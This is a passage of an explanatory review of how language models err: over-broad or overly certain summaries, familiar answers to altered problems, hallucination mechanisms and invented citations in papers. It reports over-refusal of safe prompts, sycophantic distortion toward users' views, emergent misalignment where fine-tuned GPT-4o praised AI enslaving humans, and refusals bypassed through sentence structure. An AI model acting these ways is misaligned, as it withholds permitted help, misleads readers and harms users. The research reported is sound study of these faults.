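LLMs can over-generalise when they summarise, claiming more than the source does. For example, a summary might present the result of a trial in 48 people as true of patients everywhere. A model can also give the usual answer to a problem that has been changed. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he's my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. A model may still give that answer when the riddle is rewritten to say that the surgeon is the boy's father. Models can also over-generalise from training on a narrow task, which can change how they answer unrelated requests.

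LLMs must sometimes go beyond their sources and training examples to be useful. Most of the experiments can show that a model did this, but only some can show that it was wrong to do so.

### Three ways to broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee asked ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to summarise up to 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also summarised 100 full medical articles. Two researchers coded the conclusions of every text as restricted or broad. As a check, a third researcher coded 100 texts without knowing where the summaries came from. The table applies their three kinds of broadening to the invented trial of drug A.

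| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original finding | "In the 48 adults studied, drug A lowered blood pressure more than the placebo did." |
| Quantity dropped | "Drug A lowers blood pressure in adults." |
| Past tense turned to present | "In the 48 adults studied, drug A lowers blood pressure more than the placebo does." |
| Description turned to advice | "Doctors should consider drug A for adults with high blood pressure." |

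One real abstract concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It gave the two doses tested and reported no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug effective and safe for young people with the condition. The summary omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and added the claim about safety.

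The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained a broad conclusion. One request was only for a summary, and the other added an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
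| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report most of their comparisons as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of a broad conclusion are the number of texts with one divided by the number without. For Llama's summaries and the original abstracts, the ratio is

(89/11) / (20/80) = 32.

Llama's summaries contained broad conclusions about 4.5 times as often as the abstracts did, but the odds ratio is 32, or 39 in the published analysis, which adjusts for the prompt and other conditions. An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of frequencies, which also matters for the study's best-known result, a comparison with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of a broad conclusion (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20 per cent of the experts' summaries were broad,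 that would correspond to 55 per cent of the models' summaries, a large difference but less than threefold.

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they did not test this idea.

### Whether a broader summary is a worse one

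In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that abstracts are an unusually strict standard for judging summaries, because researchers write them cautiously and go much further in their discussion sections. Readers also expect some interpretation in a summary, so a broader sentence may be a reasonable inference.

The coding treats trivial and serious changes alike. One abstract stated that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "is associated" and kept the restriction to adults with obesity, but the coding counted this as an over-generalisation, just like the claim about dulaglutide's safety. For the four oldest models, the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion equals the number that changed past tense to present under every prompt. The totals therefore seem to depend heavily on tense.

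The comparison with experts weakens Grawitch's objection, though. The *Journal Watch* summaries did not contain broad conclusions significantly more often than the articles did, so a useful summary can keep to the scope of its source, at least when specialists write it for doctors. Summaries by press officers or journalists might have over-generalised more.

Grawitch also tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with two newer models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of broadening did not reliably appear. Grawitch acknowledges that one article is very little evidence, but larger tests of newer models have since come out.

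Abstracts can also be too lax a standard. In the study, 54 per cent of the 200 abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, and a model that repeated it counted as faithful whether or not the research supported it.

### From association to cause

In a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Calvin Isch and colleagues used a standard that depends less on the authors' wording. They looked at cross-sectional studies, which observe people at a single point in time. Such a study might find that people who use social media more are also more anxious. It can't establish whether social media causes anxiety, anxious people use it more, or something else leads to both. A causal claim goes beyond the data because it extends the finding from people as they were to what would happen if they changed their habits.

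Many authors make this mistake. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), an average of 46 per cent of 194,631 cross-sectional articles used causal language in the title or abstract. In an experiment described by Silicon Canals, 887 US adults with degrees each read one of four versions of a real abstract, drawn from a set of 28, and summarised what the study showed. GPT-4.1 summarised the same texts.

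| Version of the abstract | People's summaries with a causal claim | GPT-4.1's summaries with a causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Rewritten to describe only an association | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| Original, plus a note that the study could not establish a cause | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, plus the note and feedback labelled as coming from AI | 59.4% | 30.3% |

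The second row is the clearest evidence of over-generalisation in any of the summary studies. GPT-4.1 nearly always added a causal claim, although the rewritten abstracts made none and the research could not have supported one. Half the people also added one. The note changed GPT-4.1's output far more than it changed what people wrote, but the columns are not otherwise a fair comparison of people and the model, because the two experiments addressed different questions.

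A follow-up used 100 articles and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When given an ordinary request for plain language or for the real-world significance of the research, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. Supplying the full article instead of the abstract made no detectable difference, so missing detail about each study's methods was probably not the main cause.

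The user's opinions may also affect a summary. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, cite Isch and Jennings's *Narrative License and Model Sycophancy in LLM Summaries of Scientific Work* (2026) as controlled evidence that narrative framing can lead models to distort findings sycophantically, in the direction the user seems to favour. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, a page from the lab behind the causal-language study, also warns that a model may describe the same paper differently to people with different beliefs. Comparing one summary with its source would miss this, so researchers would have to vary the user and keep the paper the same, much as in paired-prompt tests for bias.

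### From "may" to "is"

A model can keep the scope of a finding and still make it sound more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray. When a small Qwen model paraphrased the report, it gave the disease as the explanation.

Certainty distortion here means the share of rewritten texts that express more or less certainty than the original. A second LLM, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original with its rewrite twice, with the order reversed the second time. On 240 pairs, its judgements matched the average human view better than a typical individual's did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). But people agreed only weakly with one another, so any single judgement is uncertain.

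The table gives results for the largest model tested from each of three companies. The models rewrote 397 scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times* and paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
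| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

In the news task, GPT-5.4 weakened about twice as many claims as it strengthened, so inflated certainty is common but not universal. All three models mostly strengthened the radiology sentences. Journalists changed the certainty of the scientific findings in only 23.9 per cent of cases, but they had other information and purposes, so the comparison is rough.

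Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 increased the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40 per cent after paraphrasing its own output four more times. Something similar could happen if one program summarises a patient's record and others then summarise that summary. With the scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite.

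### Instructions that name the fault

These studies suggest that users should ask for the specific kind of caution they want. A general request for accuracy backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment. In the causal-language study, an explicit request for caution reduced causal claims to an average of 5 per cent across the five models, although GPT-4.1 did not improve. Belem and colleagues found that models still tilted towards greater certainty when told to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate. Adding an instruction to preserve the level of certainty largely removed the tilt.

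With all three instructions in place, models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them, but they still changed the certainty of 40.1 per cent of paraphrases, down from 50.6 per cent, and 41.9 per cent of news rewrites, down from 64.3 per cent. Although the errors roughly balance across many reports, that doesn't help a doctor who reads only one of them.

Lowering the temperature does not reliably prevent distortion either. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76 per cent lower odds of a broad conclusion at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommended the lower setting. But Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 raised distortion of certainty by 9 to 20 per cent, mostly by making claims stronger. The studies used different models and measured different changes, so both results could be right. Since the distortion persists without random sampling, randomness cannot be its main cause.

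Peters and Chin-Yee also propose that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. This would certainly improve scores on their measure, but it is less clear whether it would change what readers believe. In the causal-language experiment, removing the causal wording made people less likely to write causal summaries, but it had no detectable effect on whether they thought changing one thing would change the other.

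### Familiar answers to changed problems

Early tests of this kind altered the rules of arithmetic. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine, so 35 + 27 is 63. A model that answers 62 has applied the base-10 rule where it does not hold. Models of GPT-4's generation did much worse at such sums than at ordinary addition. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reran 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and this weakness was among those that had largely disappeared.

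In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores on medical exam questions reflect reasoning or familiar patterns. They replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which became the correct choice. On the 68 questions that remained after a clinician's check, all six models scored lower than on the originals. The drop ranged from about 9 percentage points for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

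Some of that drop may occur because the altered question is harder. The original only requires a model to rank the right answer as more plausible than the three wrong ones, whereas the altered version requires it to rule out all three, which a doctor might also find harder. Replacing one of the wrong options with "None of the other answers" would be a useful control, because the accuracy of a model that just avoided that phrase would not drop. The much smaller drop for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that reasoning before answering helps, though 68 questions are too few for precise comparisons and all six models are now old.

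*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib et al., 2025) examines an even simpler pattern, the grammatical structure of a sentence. If many geography questions in the training data are built like "Where is Paris located?", a model can learn to associate that structure with geography. Models could still answer "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar structure but no meaning.

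That reply is not obviously a fault, because people type badly and it helps them if a model can guess what a garbled question means. A better sign of over-generalisation is that models trained on artificial data did worse on factual questions when the sentence structure was associated with a different subject. Those questions had a clear meaning and a known answer, but the structure still interfered. Shaib and colleagues also showed that GPT-4o and a small open model no longer refused some harmful requests when the requests were given a structure associated with harmless tasks.

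### Training that spreads too far

Those harmful requests succeeded because the models' refusal training did not generalise far enough, but it can also generalise too far. Nobody can list every dangerous request, so developers train a model on examples and rely on it to refuse similar ones. The model may then refuse a harmless question such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program but shares a verb with questions about murder.

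Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest (2023) from 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Llama 2 refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright, while GPT-4 refused fewer than a tenth, though both models are long out of date. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its training to focus on whether the reply is safe instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse, which should make a single alarming word matter less.

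In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

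In a control experiment, the code was equally flawed but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not produce the broad misbehaviour, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. It also mattered that the user in the original examples had asked for ordinary help. Those examples fit both a narrow rule, "put security flaws in code", and a much broader one, "harm the person who asks". Nothing in the 6,000 examples favours the narrow rule, although the developers of a coding tool would never have wanted the broad one. Most answers to the selected questions still remained normal.

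Developers depend on the same kind of generalisation beyond the training examples when it is useful. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned to follow instructions from examples that were overwhelmingly in English, but it could often follow instructions in other languages.

### Telling good generalisation from bad

A system that never generalised would be no more useful than the rote memoriser in Suzuki and colleagues' proof. Current models do more than match templates. In 2026 these models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they had no stored solutions to copy.

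This is a good reply to anyone who thinks LLMs cannot generalise, but a weaker one to the evidence on summaries. A mathematician can discard a hundred failed attempts and keep the one proof that passes a computer check, whereas someone who asks for a summary usually reads the first one, which no program has checked for claims broader than the source supports. A model that can produce a new proof can still present an association as a cause when asked to write in plain language.

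Altered problems distinguish good generalisation from bad fairly well if researchers score both versions. A model that solves both the ordinary sum and the base-9 sum has applied the familiar rule only where it holds. XSTest works the same way. Betley and colleagues' control shows what the model generalised from, but whether the result is bad depends on what the developers wanted.

Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison gives no credit for a broader claim that later research confirms. A fairer test would use older trials whose findings researchers have since checked in other groups of patients, then count how often models drop the restrictions that turned out to matter. Hormone therapy would be one case. Silicon Canals recounts that an observational study linked oestrogen after menopause to a lower risk of heart disease, but randomised trials later showed the opposite, with benefits limited to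 younger women. A summary of the research would have needed to include the type of study and the women's ages.

With ordinary software, a programmer can list the valid inputs. A dosing program might accept ages from 18 to 65 and return an error for a patient of 71. Without that check, the formula would produce a dose for any age, so conventional programs can over-generalise too, but adding the check takes one line of code. An LLM has no such list, though a trial report provides part of one by stating who could take part. Before an LLM summarised the trial of drug A for Amina Yusuf, who is 71, a few lines of code could compare her age with the trial's range of 40 to 65 and add a warning. The same code could not catch a sentence that called the drug safe based on eight weeks of evidence, because the report gives no threshold for how much evidence would justify that word.

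## Measurements inside models of how these errors arise

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. These experiments suggest that a model often contains a signal that it lacks the answer, but that the signal is too weak to stop it from inventing one. Most of the evidence comes from small open models and concerns made-up facts.

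### Reading a feature and testing it

An LLM passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block of thousands of neurons processes the result. The heads and the feed-forward block add their outputs to a running total. Karvonen and Marks edited these activations to reduce hiring bias.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations x as a sum of a few patterns chosen from a very large set:

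x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each pattern dⱼ is a feature, aⱼ measures how active it is, and b is a constant. Almost all the aⱼ are zero for any one token. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for San Francisco, the scientist Rosalind Franklin and immunology.

A feature's label is a guess until someone tests it by amplifying or suppressing the feature, which means adding a positive or negative multiple of d to the activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active as it did so. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento",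 which shows that the Texas features helped produce the original answer rather than merely accompanying it.

### A familiar name with no facts behind it

Lindsey and colleagues also tested a name unfamiliar to the model by asking which sport Michael Batkin plays. When the prompt was plain text to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a chat, it replied with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

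In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default, and unfamiliar names activate them further. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the "known answer" features were amplified in a prompt about Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they were suppressed in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

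This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because of the name, and they held back the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's less famous authors.

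A model could fail in the same way when asked for the birthday of someone who appears often in its training text, but never with a birth date. This may also have happened with the obscure real papers in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The features also respond to things other than missing knowledge. In a later experiment in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, role-playing as a child made "I don't know" features more active, even though the model knew the answer.

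Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in three open models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features active on one group but not the other. One feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", but not to the real names.

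Amplifying this feature made the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Amplification also reduced later heads' attention to the name, which would make it harder for those heads to retrieve facts about the name.

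Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response. But the researchers amplified the feature by adding about twice the normal size of the activations, so the experiment does not show how much the feature contributes to an ordinary refusal.

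The kind of fact requested may also affect how often models hallucinate. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about people and things that do not exist. The models invented answers more often for relations that a simple linear formula can approximate inside the model, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. Such a formula could produce an answer for any name, known or not, which may explain the result, but a correlation does not establish the cause.

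### The commit-abstain circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights choose between answering and abstaining. Half of the questions were unanswerable, either because they had no known answer or because the passage or documents provided with them lacked the necessary information.

They measured the choice just before the first token of the reply:

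Δ = highest logit among tokens that begin an answer − highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention.

If "The" has a logit of 8.0 and "Unfortunately" has 6.5, Δ is 1.5 and the model is about to answer. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6 per cent of the time. Because every part of the model adds to the running total, the researchers could also estimate each part's contribution to Δ. They attached an adjustable gate to each candidate part and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The parts that mattered made up between 2.0 and 11.8 per cent of each model.

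Nguyen and colleagues divided these parts into those that promote answering, which tend to come earlier in the model, and those that promote abstention, which tend to come later. They then multiplied the output of the abstention parts. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that a model still tried to answer.

| Model | Normal strength | 3 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0 | 14.7 | 38.0 |
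| Phi-4 mini | 35.1 | 14.4 | 34.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 38.0 | 24.5 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7 | 22.8 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9 | 25.6 | 11.9 |
| Average of all ten | 29.6 | 19.7 | 26.5 |

Tripling the strength cut false answers by a third on average, but models also abstained on more of the answerable questions (41.5 per cent, up from 32.0). The overall share of wrong decisions therefore hardly changed (30.8 per cent before, 30.6 after). The models abstained more often but were no better at separating the questions they could answer from those they could not.

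At 100 times the normal strength, eight models returned to roughly their original rate, while the two Gemma models kept improving. The cause is a rescaling step that divides activations by their root mean square to keep their size steady. For example, the running total might be (6, 8) and an abstention part might add (1, −1).

| Strength | Total | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 7) | (1.00, 1.00) |
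| 3 | (9, 5) | (1.24, 0.69) |
| 100 | (106, −92) | (1.07, −0.93) |
| 1,000 | (1,006, −992) | (1.01, −0.99) |

At moderate strength, the result depends on both the original total and the added part. At 100 times, the original total contributes almost nothing, and a further increase has little effect. Extreme amplification therefore tests what the abstention parts do by themselves, and in most of the models they were not enough to produce an abstention.

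Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models build up a tendency to answer and correct it too weakly and too late. Their labels for the parts are less certain than this suggests. Removing the "abstention" parts should have made models answer more, but in four of the ten models it turned more answers into abstentions than abstentions into answers. Removing the "answering" parts should have made models abstain more, but on average it switched 31.7 per cent of questions from abstention to an answer and only 3.4 per cent the other way. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the "answering" parts also help to separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

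Training a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's parts, to decide when the model should abstain, worked better than amplifying the circuit. The classifier was right 81.4 per cent of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own Δ, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. These figures imply that false answers fell much less, from 29.6 to about 25 per cent. The classifier also helped on two larger models, but none of this work covers wrong answers to questions that have a right answer.

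### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict a false answer. They asked six open models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. This excluded errors due to random sampling. They measured each neuron's contribution while the model wrote the answer, then trained a classifier to predict false answers using as few neurons as possible.

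Fewer than 0.1 per cent of neurons were enough to classify 70 to 84 per cent of new trivia answers correctly as true or false, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The same number of randomly chosen neurons gave 56 to 68 per cent accuracy, so some of the information is spread widely. The selected neurons were also enough to classify most answers to questions about things that do not exist, but for Llama 3.1 8B their accuracy was below chance.

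Amplifying the neurons generally made models more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading text in the prompt, give up a correct answer when challenged and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user. This tendency would link invented facts to some cases of misread context, such as accepting a film scene that does not exist. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, which fits the statistical argument that hallucination begins in pretraining.

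Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two models with 4 billion weights. They could again predict errors, but 19 of the 22 neurons they checked were closely correlated in activity with neurons outside the selected set. If two neurons rise and fall together, a classifier limited to a few neurons will include one almost arbitrarily and leave out the other. Suppressing the included neuron may then leave much of the same signal in the other.

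Suppressing the neurons reduced accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent in one model and from 48.6 to 47.7 in the other. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so the models did not necessarily give more false answers. The effect was also small, and suppressing random neurons in the first model gave an accuracy of 48.2 per cent. The neurons are useful for detecting errors, but these results don't show that hallucination happens in them. *HalluSAE* (2026) found more specific signals. Some features were active mainly when a model swapped one number for another, and others mainly when it swapped names.

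### Stored knowledge and the text in the prompt

A prompt can contradict what a model learned in training, as the outdated medical guidelines did. A standard test is to tell a model that the capital of Poland is London and then ask it for the capital of Poland. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran this test on 31 open models with 47,299 combinations of country and false capital, as well as smaller sets of other facts.

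Larger models more often gave the answer from training, partly because they had learned more facts. Post-training had no consistent effect: it raised the share of answers from training by 20.9 percentage points in one group of Ministral models and lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3 models. Rewording the question could change that share by 80 points or more in one model, so a result from one wording is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general. Every model was more likely to follow the false claim when a longer, coherent passage supported it.

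How well a model knows a fact also affects whether it follows a prompt that contradicts that fact. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a Llama model followed the prompt 84.6 per cent of the time when its knowledge was least certain and 53.8 per cent when it was most certain. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that such conflicts do the most harm on tasks that need stored knowledge.

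Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, traced part of the mechanism in models that accept images. They gave each model a false statement about a building, artwork or celebrity, then identified the subject by name or by picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B answered from memory rather than from the false statement 2 per cent of the time if the building was named, and 83 per cent of the time if it was shown in a picture.

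Feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers normally retrieve stored facts about a name, but attention to the contradictory text suppresses this retrieval. When Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the name to that text, models gave more answers from memory. Restoring the feed-forward blocks' original output largely reversed the change, so the attention must have been acting through those blocks. A picture takes more layers to identify, and by then the stored facts have already entered the running sum of layer outputs. But the gap between names and pictures was small in Gemma 3 27B, so the delay does not have the same effect in every model.

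Researchers have also tried to control whether a model relies on its memory or on the context. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided attention heads into "memory heads" and "context heads" and removed some of them to favour one source. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the two roles overlap, so this division is too simple. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) identified a single direction in the activations that controls which source the model uses, at least in models that are good at following an instruction about which to use.

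Such an edit can make a model copy from the prompt more easily than it can make the model answer from memory. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) could make three small models copy from the prompt with an edit of strength 3, but needed a strength of 30 to restore answers from memory. At 100, the text became incoherent. Even a perfect edit would not settle whether the model should use the prompt or its memory, since a guideline in the prompt may be new or withdrawn.

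### How far the evidence goes

If changing a model's internal activity changes its answer, that activity can affect that answer in that model, but this does not show that it caused the original error, especially if the change was much larger than any that occurs naturally. The Karpathy experiment is more persuasive evidence of what caused the error because it suppressed activity already present when the model made the mistake.

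Most of these models have fewer than 15 billion weights, and several effects were weaker in larger ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, but it dates from October 2024. Outside researchers cannot repeat such experiments on the leading commercial models.

Much less of this research covers misread context or over-generalisation than invented facts. The prompts about capitals test whether a model follows a sentence it has received, but not whether it loses track of a request over several messages. A useful experiment on over-generalisation would check whether features for "48 adults" and "eight weeks" are still active when a model writes that a drug "lowers blood pressure". If they are, the model has kept the restrictions but left them out of the summary, and if not, the problem arose earlier.

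### Tracing a fault through source code

An engineer can step through the code of an accounting program such as Horizon until a value differs from the specification. A researcher with an open model has equally good access in some ways, because software can record every activation and, if the arithmetic is repeatable, reproduce the run exactly.

But there is no specification for what an activation in the twelfth layer should be. Researchers have to infer what it represents from examples, and Lindsey and colleagues did so using a simplified replacement for parts of the model. Their explanation of the Karpathy error is closer to a well-tested hypothesis than to a line of faulty code. Repairs are also harder to confine. A programmer can correct one formula and run the existing tests to check that nothing else has changed. When researchers strengthened the parts of ten models involved in abstention,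 the models' answers to questions they had been right to answer changed too.

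## Errors found in deployed products, court filings and scientific papers

Invented sources regularly get past the people responsible for checking them, and have appeared in court filings, journal articles and a consultancy's report. Researchers have measured the problem by searching for cited papers that do not exist, grading the answers of commercial products and collecting court decisions about invented cases. Most of this evidence concerns hallucination. Invented cases are usually easier to detect than biased decisions or over-broad summaries because anyone can look up a case by name.

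### References to papers that do not exist

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count, based on a check of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers came from three archives of preprints (papers posted before peer review): arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The rest were a random 10 per cent of recent papers in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles.

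The team's software extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large publication databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found a match for 95.1 per cent of references. Many of the others cited non-academic sources or had titles that the software had extracted badly. The team used GPT-4o mini to remove the non-academic ones, which left 2.33 per cent of references unmatched. A second attempt at extracting the titles reduced this to 1.54 per cent. Finally, Zhao and colleagues searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a clear match there, or if several papers there cited a work with the same title.

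Some of the remaining unmatched references were real, because databases miss obscure publications and software misreads unusual formatting. These problems existed before ChatGPT, but in all four collections the unmatched share was fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues used the earlier share as a baseline for ordinary errors and counted only the excess as hallucinated. As a hypothetical example, if 0.5 per cent of references were unmatched in 2021 and 0.9 per cent in 2025, the estimate would be 0.4 per cent, or four in every nine unmatched references. The method cannot identify which references were hallucinated, and it relies on ordinary errors staying at the earlier rate.

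| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The August numbers add up to 12,738. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for all of 2025, assuming that the trends continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, which has a low rate but a very large number of references. SSRN has the highest rate, but its August data may be incomplete. If its 767 hallucinated references are 1.91 per cent of the total, SSRN had only about 40,000 references that month, far below its average over the study.

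The rise coincides with the spread of LLMs, and other evidence suggests that they caused it. arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44). The same was true of individual papers. The steepest increase began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reflects newer tools that search the web and gather citations automatically. That is slightly surprising, since search reduced invented references in Fan and colleagues' tests, but the total could still have risen if many more researchers began asking for references.

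The estimate is probably too low for the kind of error it covers. A reference that combines a real title with the wrong authors counts as real. An invented title also counts as real if enough papers have repeated it, because it then passes the Google Scholar check. The estimate also excludes cases where a real paper is cited for a claim it does not make, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common.

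These figures do not measure how often models invent references, because authors remove some of the inventions before posting a paper. Suppose models supplied 5 per cent of all references on arXiv and a fifth of those did not exist. If nobody checked, 1 per cent of all references would be false, so the actual 0.39 per cent would mean that authors had caught about 60 per cent of the inventions. If models supplied only 2 per cent and invented a fifth of them, the unchecked rate would be 0.40 per cent, and authors would have caught almost none. Nobody knows the true share, so the 0.39 per cent could mean that authors catch most invented references or almost none.

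### Who cites them and who gets the credit

On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10 per cent of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most false references are therefore scattered through papers whose other sources are real, where they are harder to notice, rather than concentrated in a few fraudulent papers.

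Less experienced researchers were more likely to include hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues counted the publications up to 2022 of each paper's last author, who in many fields is the senior member of the team. On arXiv, last authors whose papers had hallucinated references had 62 per cent fewer publications than those of comparable papers. In PubMed Central, they had 27 per cent fewer. Small teams and sole authors also had higher rates. Someone who knows a field well may recognise that a title is wrong, and a larger team has more people who might do so.

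By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that LLMs have helped inexperienced or careless researchers produce more papers. It may also mean that the groups most likely to add false references are writing a growing share of the literature.

Hallucinated references can still name real people. On arXiv, names in hallucinated references were 22 per cent less likely to match an existing researcher than names in other references. The researchers who did match had 69 per cent more publications and 58 per cent more citations than those named in comparable real references. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common in hallucinated references, a result that Zhao and colleagues describe as suggestive.

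The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers. This probably affects who gets credit more than the invented references do, because real references vastly outnumber them. As in paired-prompt experiments, the bias is visible only in a comparison. However, the people writing these papers may have preferred famous names even without an LLM, so the comparison does not isolate the model's contribution.

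### What moderators and journals let through

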